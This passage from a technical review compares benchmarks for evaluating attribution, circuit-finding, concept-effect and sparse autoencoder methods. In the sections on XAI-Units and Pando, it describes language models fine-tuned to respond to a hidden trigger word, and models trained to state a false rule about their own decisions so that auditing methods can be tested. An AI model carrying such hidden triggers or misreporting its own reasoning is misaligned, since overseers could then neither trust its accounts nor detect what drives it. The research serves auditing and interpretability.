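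No method was best overall, and models with similar accuracy often produced very different attributions. Most methods did worse with smoothed background noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated. In the moving and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods.

The edge detector's success is a reason to be cautious about the test as well as the methods, because the detector processes only the image and its score can't reflect anything about the model. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes in the moving task stand out more than real objects usually do, because they had to make the shapes prominent for the models to reach 80% accuracy.

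### The suppressor example

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop on smoothed backgrounds to *suppressor variables*, which are unrelated to the label but help a model cancel noise in other features. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and d is independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d. The best linear model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals z, so it needs x₂ even though x₂ alone provides no information about the label.

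Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model that predicts the disease may use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

The credit x₂ should get depends on the target. If z = 1 and d = 1, the inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and the output is 1.

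| Target quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect, with a substitute value of 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Shapley value, with a baseline of 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Causal effect of raising the feature from 0, including effects on the other feature | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0 |

The causal effect of x₂ is 0 because x₂ is part of x₁. Raising x₂ by 1 also raises x₁ by 1, and the output stays the same.

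Haufe and colleagues regard credit for x₂ as misleading. People use attributions to check whether a model relies on medically sensible features, to find new scientific relationships and to choose what to change in the world, and all three uses require features related to the label. The methods that credit suppressors include LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients. Haufe and colleagues add that removing x₂ alone produces inputs that cannot occur, since x₁ always contains the same noise.

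They also criticise tests that remove highly ranked features and measure the loss of accuracy. In the example, replacing x₂ with 0 lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%, so methods score better on such a test if they assign importance to x₂.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, take the opposing view. They derive the correct answer from the model's formula and call data-based checks subjective or proxies. Under their definition, x₁ and x₂ contribute 2 and −1 to x₁ − x₂, so a score of 0 for x₂ would be an error.

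One study tested five methods on 2,000 random formulas and on models trained with real data. All the models were sums of terms, so each term's true contribution was known. Some terms involved several features. If a term combined two features, the study compared the sum of those features' scores with the value of the term. SHAP came closest to the true contributions on every real dataset. On one model of Boston house prices, its average cosine distance from them was 0.001, compared with 0.709 for LIME. All the methods became less accurate as the formulas included more interactions between features.

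Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features, did worse than SHAP. But SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, which can credit a feature that the model ignores, so part of its measured error comes from estimating a different quantity.

A third group scores methods against causal effects. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) generated data from known causal equations and calculated how the model's output would change if someone set one feature and let the effects spread to the others. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attributions should account for such dependencies, but prefer attributions that do when the goal is to understand the process behind the data. Their definition gives x₂ no credit, and Haufe and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason.

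Crediting x₂ is therefore an error if the score is supposed to show which features are related to the label, but correct if it is supposed to show which features the model uses. The planted pixels in XAI-TRIS follow the first definition. The lower scores on smoothed backgrounds show that people can't safely read the attributions as maps of the informative pixels, which Clark and colleagues believe people often do. The scores don't show that the methods misdescribe the models, because a method that perfectly estimated removal effects could also lose points there.

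### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers can be certain of what a model uses by choosing its weights themselves. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks that each perform one simple behaviour and paired them with synthetic data, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of five methods on some of these tests.

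| Method | Conflict, handcrafted | Conflict, trained | Interaction, handcrafted | OR, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation sampling for Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME, without regularisation | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

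In the conflict test, some features cancel the effects of others. In the interaction test, one feature is a switch that determines the weight of another. In the OR test, the output is true if any input is true.

Some of these errors arise because a method estimates a different quantity from the reference value. Suppose a feature has the value 2, and its weight is 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on. With the switch on, the output is 6. Gradient times input gives the feature 3 × 2 = 6, and because its error is zero, the reference value must also be 6. But the feature's Shapley value is 4, the average of the 2 it adds with the switch off and the 6 it adds with the switch on. The switch gets the other 2. A perfect Shapley estimator would therefore be off by 2 on each input.

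KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as permutation sampling, so its larger errors need another explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods based on a linear fit struggle with non-linear models. Too few samples is a more likely cause, because KernelSHAP's fit gives the exact Shapley values for any model once it covers all the feature sets. If so, these results are evidence about the software settings, not the method.

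The tests also exposed a mistake in Captum, a widely used software library. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class and so can't affect the prediction. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave these features a lot of credit, with an average error of 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalisation step for one type of output, and Captum applied it to another. Following the paper reduced the error to 0. Tests with a planted answer are well suited to finding errors like this, where the correct answer is not in dispute.

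For text, the team fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured the share of attribution that fell on that word. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, the share was 1.00 for removing one word at a time, 0.67 for permutation sampling, 0.37 for LIME, 0.14 for KernelSHAP and 0.04 for integrated gradients. In the less reliable version, no method's share was above 0.08. Shares this low might mean that the methods failed or that other words also influenced the model, and the planted word alone isn't enough to tell which.

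### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth avoid this ambiguity by measuring what each trained model uses. They generated 50,500 images of 50 artificial bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possibilities. The researchers can delete any part and measure how its removal affects the model.

Deleting part of an ordinary photograph creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the model may respond to the strangeness of the image instead of the missing part. Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training set. They labeled each of these birds with every species that has all of its remaining parts, and gave those species equal probability.

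Attribution methods score pixels, while other explanations may point to example images or regions. To compare them, Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation into one number per part, for instance by adding up the attributions of the pixels in the beak. They then correlate these numbers with the effects of removing each part. They compare 24 combinations of models and explanation methods this way, but warn that comparisons between different types of explanation are not completely fair, because there may be several reasonable ways to do the conversion.

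Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy, such as when either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference treats the parts as if the model processed them separately. Another of their tests takes the sets of parts that are each enough to identify a species and measures how much of the best-matching set an explanation includes. An explanation that included all five parts would get a full score, so they added a test that penalises irrelevant parts.

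### Transformers trained to implement a circuit

Planting an internal mechanism is harder than planting a relevant feature. The tool Tracr can translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. But most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks that implement a known circuit but have more ordinary weights.

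The starting point was an existing method that assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. During training, the method overwrites a variable with its value from a second input, does the same to the assigned component, and penalises any difference between the program's output and the network's. This training does not stop other components from also taking part in the computation.

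For example, suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components that compute 3x + 2, x and −x. The last two cancel, so overwriting the first component always gives the right output. But when the input is 1, overwriting the second component with its value for an input of 4 raises the output from 5 to 8, although this component is supposed to do nothing. Gupta and colleagues therefore also overwrite unassigned components during training and penalise any change in the output.

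InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for the indirect-object task. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the planted circuit above a random one outside it.

ACDC, which intervenes on connections directly, did significantly better than three of the other methods, including plain attribution patching. Its results did not differ significantly from those of EAP-IG. Earlier tests on circuits that people had worked out by hand showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns which components can be switched off. On InterpBench, ACDC did better than subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

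The result for attribution patching is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every intervention on the validation data gave the right output. Small gradients would put attribution patching at a disadvantage specific to these networks. On the ordinary language models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, attribution patching did almost as well as EAP-IG.

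### Pando's decision trees

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted a rule in a larger model and tested whether access to the model's internals helps anyone discover it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to answer yes or no according to its own random decision tree. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car from a description with ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, of which only one to four affect the answer.

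A weakness of many tests of this kind is that simply asking the model may reveal the answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to explain a false rule based on other fields, and a third to give no explanation.

Their comparison also holds the inputs fixed. For each model, every method gets the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the method's own output on only those inputs. One language model uses this information to write a rule, and another applies the rule to 90 new inputs. A method therefore can't gain an advantage from more inputs or better-chosen ones. AuditBench, a test of practical auditing, doesn't fix the inputs this way.

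The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points.

| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
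| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but with a program that searches decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

RelP resembles attribution patching but uses different rules for the backward pass. The logit lens translates intermediate activations directly into predicted words. Circuit tracing builds a graph of the features that influence an output.

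When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the two gradient-based methods improved on the ten answers alone by about 3 to 5 points, while the other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. The program in the last row had no access to the model's internals, but it came within 0.2 points of RelP for models with false explanations because its designers told it that the rule was a decision tree. Auditors of real models would seldom know the form of the rule, but the result shows that better use of the same ten answers can help almost as much as the best internal method.

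Accuracy understates how much RelP revealed. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well each written rule identified the relevant fields, penalising both missing and superfluous ones. For models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4% and the ten answers alone scored 61.6%. Predicting the decisions also requires knowing the threshold or category at each branching point, and a tree with four fields has 15 of these points.

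An analysis of the scores for car purchases suggests why the other methods performed poorly. Whether a field was part of the planted rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% in the logit lens's. Which field was being scored, regardless of the rule, explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens mostly detected that the model had read a word such as "colour", whether or not colour affected the decision.

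### Texts that differ in one concept

The methods above score words, pixels or components, but a person may want to know how a broader concept affects a model, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. The individual causal concept effect is

effect = f(text with the concept changed) − f(original text),

where f gives the model's probability for each class. Averaging this over many texts gives the concept's overall effect. Calculating it is easy once someone has the changed text, so the main problem is deciding what that text should be.

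For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. They asked them to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. For instance, "excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster". This produced 15,089 texts in total. Other workers then rated each aspect of every text, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

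Methods for explaining concepts return very different things, so Abraham and colleagues adapted each of them to return a predicted change for every class:

| Method | How it produces the predicted change |
|---|---|
| Matching | Find another real text with the desired concept values and subtract the model's outputs |
| Conditional expectation | Subtract the average output for texts with the old value from the average for texts with the new value |
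| S-Learner | Fit a simple model that predicts the output from the concepts, then change one concept in it |
| TCAV | Measure the slope of each class's output in the direction that represents the concept |
| ConceptSHAP | Calculate a Shapley value of the concept for each class |
| Concept erasure | Delete the concept from the model's activations and compare the outputs |

This puts the estimates in the same form, but they don't always measure the same effect. TCAV doesn't take the new value of the concept as an input, so for a given review it gives the same estimate for changing the food from good to bad as for deleting any mention of it. In one of CEBaB's models, the first change lowered the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and the second by 0.82. Similarly, concept erasure can only estimate the effect of deletion.

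The error is the distance between the predicted change and the measured one. Suppose a change moves the probabilities of two classes by (−0.4, 0.4), and a method predicts (−0.2, 0.2). The cosine distance is 0 because the predicted direction is right. The ordinary distance between the two vectors and the difference between their lengths are both 0.28. Abraham and colleagues reported all three measures. Matching, included as a simple baseline, was the best method overall, and only concept erasure tied with it on direction.

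Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specifies how each concept depends on others and on random noise. Their three datasets simulate interviews about workplace violence, posts about medical symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. They produce each pair of texts in four steps:

1. Draw the noise and calculate the value of every concept.
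2. Have GPT-4o write a text from those values, a story template and an invented persona, with no randomness in its choice of words.
3. Set one concept to a new value, keep the noise fixed, and recalculate all the concepts that depend on it.
4. Have GPT-4o write the new text with the same template and persona.

Recalculating the dependent concepts changes which effect is measured. Suppose a screening model scores applicants only on education, and the equations imply that an applicant would have had less education if her gender had been different. A human editor who changes only her gender would find an effect of 0. LIBERTy would also reduce her education, so her score would fall. The human edit measures the direct effect of gender, while LIBERTy measures the total effect, including the part that works through education.

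The next table shows results averaged over five models. The error is the mean of the three distances. The order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes would raise a class's probability more. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
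| Matching with general-purpose text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method had an error of 0.16 on DeBERTa, which was fine-tuned for the task, but 0.48 on GPT-4o, which was not. Its advantage may therefore depend on how similar the explained model is to the model that does the matching.

Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that edits by a language model beat matching on CEBaB, the reverse of the ranking on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model can imitate how people edit short reviews, which helps it on CEBaB without making its explanations faithful to how the data arose. But LIBERTy may favour matching for a similar reason, since the candidate texts come from the same equations and writer as the reference texts. Each benchmark suits methods that resemble the way its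 makers produced the answers, so neither ranking is likely to hold for all texts.

LIBERTy's effects are exact only for its artificial world, so Toker and colleagues call its references "silver." Nobody knows the equations for real texts, and human edits are still the more practical option for them.

### Did the model learn only what was planted?

When researchers plant an answer in a model, ordinary training produces a realistic model that may not follow the intended rule. Training that forces the model to follow the rule makes the answer more certain, but the model may be unlike any that people want to explain.

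Clark and colleagues point out that an image model may use only some of the planted pixels, and that an explanation showing just those pixels would be equally correct. In XAI-Units' image test, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the planted shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer trained on the same type of data. The transformer may have relied more on the background, or the attribution methods may have described it less accurately.

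FunnyBirds and the concept benchmarks avoid this problem because they measure each model's response to a change. LIBERTy's equations imply an average sensitivity to gender of 1.27 in the workplace dataset. The measured sensitivity was 1.31 for a fine-tuned Qwen model but 0.23 for a Llama model without that fine-tuning, so scoring explanations of the Llama model against the equations would have been a mistake.

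InterpBench is the most thorough attempt to force a model to follow the planted mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing components outside the circuit with their average activity had no effect, as intended, but setting them to zero changed the output. They write that this "may indicate that InterpBench circuits are not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable substitute.

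Their training method allows this pattern. If a component always outputs 2, replacing that output with its value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to 0 removes a constant that the rest of the network may need. The planted circuit correctly accounts for the differences between inputs, which this component doesn't affect, but it doesn't include everything the network needs to work.

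### Do the models resemble ordinary ones?

Gupta and colleagues checked that the weights in their InterpBench networks were distributed much like those in normally trained networks. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected and compared how accurate the networks remained. The InterpBench networks resembled normally trained ones more closely than Tracr's did. But Gupta and colleagues caution that their networks are very small and perform only one task each, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

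They still see the benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on advanced ones. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for Pando. But a method can also fail because of something peculiar to the artificial model, such as InterpBench's small gradients. In XAI-Units, for example, the error of integrated gradients on the handcrafted conflict network was about three times that of permutation sampling (0.175 compared with 0.055). On trained networks, the two were nearly equal, at 0.060 and 0.068. Lee and colleagues think that the handcrafted network blocks the gradient completely when one feature cancels another, whereas a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

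Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested this concern on Pando. They compared 80 of its models that had learned to answer without explanations with the original Gemma model. Their conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original's. Their step-by-step reasoning had a naturalness score of 46.7%, where 100% means a judge can't distinguish it from the original model's.

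The team then replanted the same rules using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. This restored much of the lost quality. When they repeated Pando's comparison with nine tools, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had improved most. Changes in the quality scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement.

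Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 versions of another small model with planted quirks. The rank correlation between the logit lens's success and a version's general knowledge was 0.76. The versions contain only three different quirks, so they provide less evidence than 19 independent models would.

Some of the logit lens's poor performance on Pando may therefore come from damage done by the fine-tuning. The evidence is correlational, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten answers alone on less damaged models. Such models may also be easier to question, so the advantage of internal methods could shrink even if their accuracy rises. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a released Pando model gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision, while the retrained version did.

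Wang and colleagues also propose moving a fine-tuned model's weights part of the way back towards the original model's, which keeps more of its general ability but can weaken the planted behaviour. Benchmark builders could plant each rule with several training procedures and report whether the ranking of methods stays the same. If the ranking changes, it partly reflects how the models were trained.

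## Scores used when there is no agreed target

Most models that people want to explain have no planted answer, and many attribution methods are meant only to find what is "important". Without a target quantity there is no reference value, so researchers use a *stand-in score*, a number they can calculate for any explanation and expect to improve as explanations get better. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that such scores are objective and save the time and cost of experiments with people. However, a method can get a better score without describing the model any better.

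### Deletion and insertion curves

To score an explanation by *deletion*, researchers replace the input's features with a neutral value one at a time, from highest attribution score to lowest, and run the model after each replacement. If the explanation ranks the right features first, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of output against features replaced counts as better. *Insertion* starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly and a larger area counts as better.

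Suppose a model computes 4x₁ + 6x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), and the neutral value is 0. The removal effects are (4, 6, 6) and the Shapley values are (4, 3, 3). The table shows the outputs as inputs are removed in the order each set of scores implies, and in the order with the best possible deletion score. It uses the average output as a proxy for the area.

| Order | Where it comes from | Outputs, deletion | Average | Outputs, insertion | Average |
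|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Shapley values | 10, 6, 0, 0 | 4 | 0, 4, 4, 10 | 4.5 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | Removal effects | 10, 4, 4, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 0, 6, 10 | 4 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | Search for the best deletion score | 10, 4, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 0, 4, 10 | 3.5 |

The exact removal effects have the worst deletion score, because removing x₃ changes nothing once x₂ is 0. The order with the best deletion score has the worst insertion score, and it separates x₂ from x₃ although they play identical roles in the model. Wang and Wang (2024) showed that one can choose an order by directly optimising its deletion score. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026), the resulting orders change the prediction as much as possible but don't reflect how the model behaves.

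Deletion therefore favours methods that compute nearly the same thing as the score. In the example, a method that kept removing whichever feature lowered the output most would find the order with the best score. Deletion also favours methods that use the same substitute value, or baseline, as the score. If the score treats black pixels as absent, a method that does the same should tend to score better than one that treats blurred pixels as absent, regardless of how well each estimates its own target. Cai and colleagues argue that the score should use the method's own baseline, since the attributions have no meaning without it. That is right for checking one method, but it prevents a fair ranking of methods with different baselines.

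*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) applied deletion to models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Letters of the sequence were replaced with N, which stands for an unknown letter. For the protein CTCF, the output of one model fell fastest with in silico mutagenesis, a method that changes one letter at a time and records the effect. This is not surprising, because in silico mutagenesis is almost the same operation as deletion.

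For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, the output stayed high for most of the deletion whichever method set the order. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably found what drives the predictions. But SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so the model may rely on the overall mix of letters. In that case no order could lower the output quickly, and even a perfect explanation would score poorly. Searching for the best order, as in the table, would show how much better a method could have scored.

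Deletion also creates unnatural inputs, such as a photograph with half its pixels greyed out. Part of the change in output may occur because the image is strange, since most existing models, unlike the FunnyBirds models, were not trained on incomplete images.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in 2019 to deal with unnatural inputs:

1. Calculate attribution scores for every image in the training and test data.
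2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 90%.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

The new model has been trained on altered images, so they are no longer unlike its training data. A larger loss of accuracy counts as evidence for a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues found that, by this standard, many popular methods were no better than choosing pixels to remove at random.

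However, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures how much information about the labels remains in the data, which need not match what the original model used. Suppose either of two features is enough to predict the label, but the original model uses only one. A perfect explanation attributes the prediction entirely to that feature. When that feature is removed, the retrained model learns to use the other and is just as accurate, so the perfect explanation gets the worst possible score.

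Cai and colleagues found that negative scores cause another problem for ROAR. Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which makes the probability of "cat" 0.88. A furry ear then adds 1 to the cat score and 2 to the dog score. The ear is evidence for a cat, but it lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.73, so a correct attribution for that probability gives the ear a negative score. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, so the ear remains and the retrained model can learn to recognise cats from it.

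Experiments on three small image datasets reproduced Hooker and colleagues' result. With 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal. The order of the three methods varied by dataset, with integrated gradients first on one and last on another.

The proposed remedy is to keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, so that higher accuracy after retraining counts as better. A version that retrains only the model's last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time, runs about 100 times faster. Integrated gradients did best under these tests on all three datasets.

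Cai and colleagues treat this as support for the new tests, because they expected on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients would do best. But they filled the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may have helped it. Also, a score that is trusted because it gives the expected ranking can't provide independent evidence for that ranking.

The expectation failed on SwinT, a large image model, where integrated gradients did little better than random. One explanation from Cai and colleagues uses the function (x₁ − x₂)². At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0 although both influence the output, which they describe as underestimating the inputs' importance. However, the output is 0 at both points, so there is no change in output to divide between the inputs, and the exact Shapley values are also 0. The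 removal effect of each input is −1, so the zeros are an error only if removal effects are the target.

### How often methods and scores disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) drew wide attention to disagreement between attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all knew that the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods, but still expected the methods to agree on the top features and their order.

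Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and *rank agreement* also requires each feature to be in the same position. If one method's top five are A, B, C, D, E and another's are B, C, D, E, A, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Other measures compare the signs of the scores or the order of chosen features. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary way of settling disagreements, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way of settling them.

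But accurate methods with different targets can differ even in how they rank the inputs, as the plain gradient and gradient times input did for a linear function. Counting disagreements therefore shows that users can't swap one method for another, but it doesn't show how many of the methods are inaccurate.

More recent results are similar. Zhou and colleagues compared five methods on their DNA models, and the highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.37. They also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of positions on both lists by the number on either list. The highest average was 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20, although they describe it as agreement on fewer than half. Most researchers in the field would not notice such disagreements, because 86% of the 3,575 genomics papers the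 team reviewed used only one method. The team used a language model to extract the data for this review.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) asked in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* whether the scores agree with each other. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 7,560 combinations of datasets, models, 17 attribution methods and 20 scores. Eleven of the scores, including deletion and insertion, assess whether an explanation follows the model's behaviour. Six assess how stable the explanation is, and three assess how simple it is.

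For each method, the team tested whether the scores within a group ranked it more consistently than random rankings would. On image data, the ranks passed this test in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM. The significance threshold was 10%, so about one case in ten would pass by chance. For KernelSHAP and two other methods related to Shapley values, the scores agreed in most cases. In a paper that reports only one or two scores, the choice of scores could therefore change how good some methods appear.

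Agreement between scores doesn't prove they are right, either. The three simplicity scores almost always agreed, but Klein and colleagues suspect that they measure the wrong thing. The scores treat each pixel separately, so 500 pixels scattered over an image count as simpler than a solid patch of 2,500, although most people would find the patch easier to understand.

Klein and colleagues recommend ranking methods by many scores and reporting both the average rank and its spread. This makes it harder to choose a score because it favors a particular method, and a wide spread shows that the scores conflict. But averaging would not remove a mistake that several scores share, and if the scores have different targets, their average has no clear target.

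### Using another method as the reference

Some researchers compare a new method with an established one instead of choosing a score. The online catalogue that accompanies Dembinsky and colleagues' review cites five studies that compare attributions with SHAP's estimates. Another study uses occlusion as the standard for images.

Exact Shapley values are a valid reference for methods that estimate the same Shapley values, but SHAP's output is itself an estimate and has errors. In the example 4x₁ + 6x₂x₃, KernelSHAP returns (4, 0, 6) instead of the exact values (4, 3, 3) if it evaluates only the sets {x₁} and {x₂} besides the empty and full sets. If that output is used as the reference, the exact Shapley values have a mean absolute error of 2, while a method that repeats the same sampling error has an error of 0. The exact removal effects, (4, 6, 6), also have an error of 2, but much of it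 arises because removal effects are a different quantity from Shapley values.

A study that scored removal effects against Shapley values would only measure how similar the two quantities are for the model tested, even if the Shapley values were precise.

Other studies treat agreement among several methods as a sign that all of them are right. The catalogue cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues that methods can share biases. For example, the plain gradient and gradient times input both miss a feature's effect where the model's output has levelled off. Adding more methods that use the gradient at that one point would increase agreement without providing new evidence.

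### Reconstruction, sparsity and descriptions

The lack of a reference value is harder to avoid for sparse autoencoders. Researchers can measure what happens when they remove a feature, but nobody knows which features a language model really has, or whether a unique list exists. The usual scores measure three other properties.

*Reconstruction* measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the model's activations. One version, explained variance, is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Another inserts the reconstructed activations into the language model and measures its loss, the error in predicting the next word:

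loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

If a model's loss is 3.0 originally, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the fraction of loss recovered is (12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3.0), or 0.97. This is close to a perfect score of 1, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 10%.

*Sparsity* is the average number of features active at once. Researchers usually compare reconstruction at equal sparsity, but this can mislead. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for each activation, and explain nothing. Optimizing for sparsity can also distort the features. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder that learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal" needs only one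 active feature for a pig instead of two.

The *automated description score* measures how accurately a language model can use a description of a feature to predict which texts will activate it. The same language model writes the description from other texts that activate the feature. A feature that activates only on the word "Tuesday" can get an excellent score whether or not the model being studied uses it for anything.

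*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested reconstruction scores on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations equally well, with an explained variance of 0.71. However, TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three types recovered 7% to 9%.

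### Whether better scores go together

SAEBench tests more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity didn't reliably go with better results elsewhere. Their main example is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and specific features at the same time. It reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and a related type, BatchTopK, but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity:

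- *Feature absorption* checks for gaps like "mammal except pig".
- *Sparse probing* tests whether one or a few features can identify a concept, such as a profession.
- *RAVEL* edits features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether removing a few features corrects it.
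- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether removing the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class.

Size produced a similar conflict. Larger autoencoders generally had better reconstruction and description scores, but most types became worse at keeping concepts separate.

These five measures are stand-ins, and in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found serious faults in two of them. Chanin, who was also on the SAEBench team, ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The table shows how much the scores from two single runs must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

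| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, an autoencoder would have to nearly double its TPP score before a single run could show an improvement.

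Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and built a perfect one from the true features. SCR, at its usual setting of ten removed features, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35. With 500 features removed, its rank correlation with the accuracy of the recovered features was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. On a real language model, the SCR and TPP scores with 500 features removed fell as the autoencoders trained. Sparse probing had a better correlation, of up to 0.87, but almost every autoencoder scored above 99% on one of its simpler tasks, which makes it hard to distinguish good autoencoders on that task.

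The evidence favoring Matryoshka autoencoders therefore comes mainly from absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. SAEBench's general conclusion still holds without SCR and TPP, because the other measures don't track reconstruction quality. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

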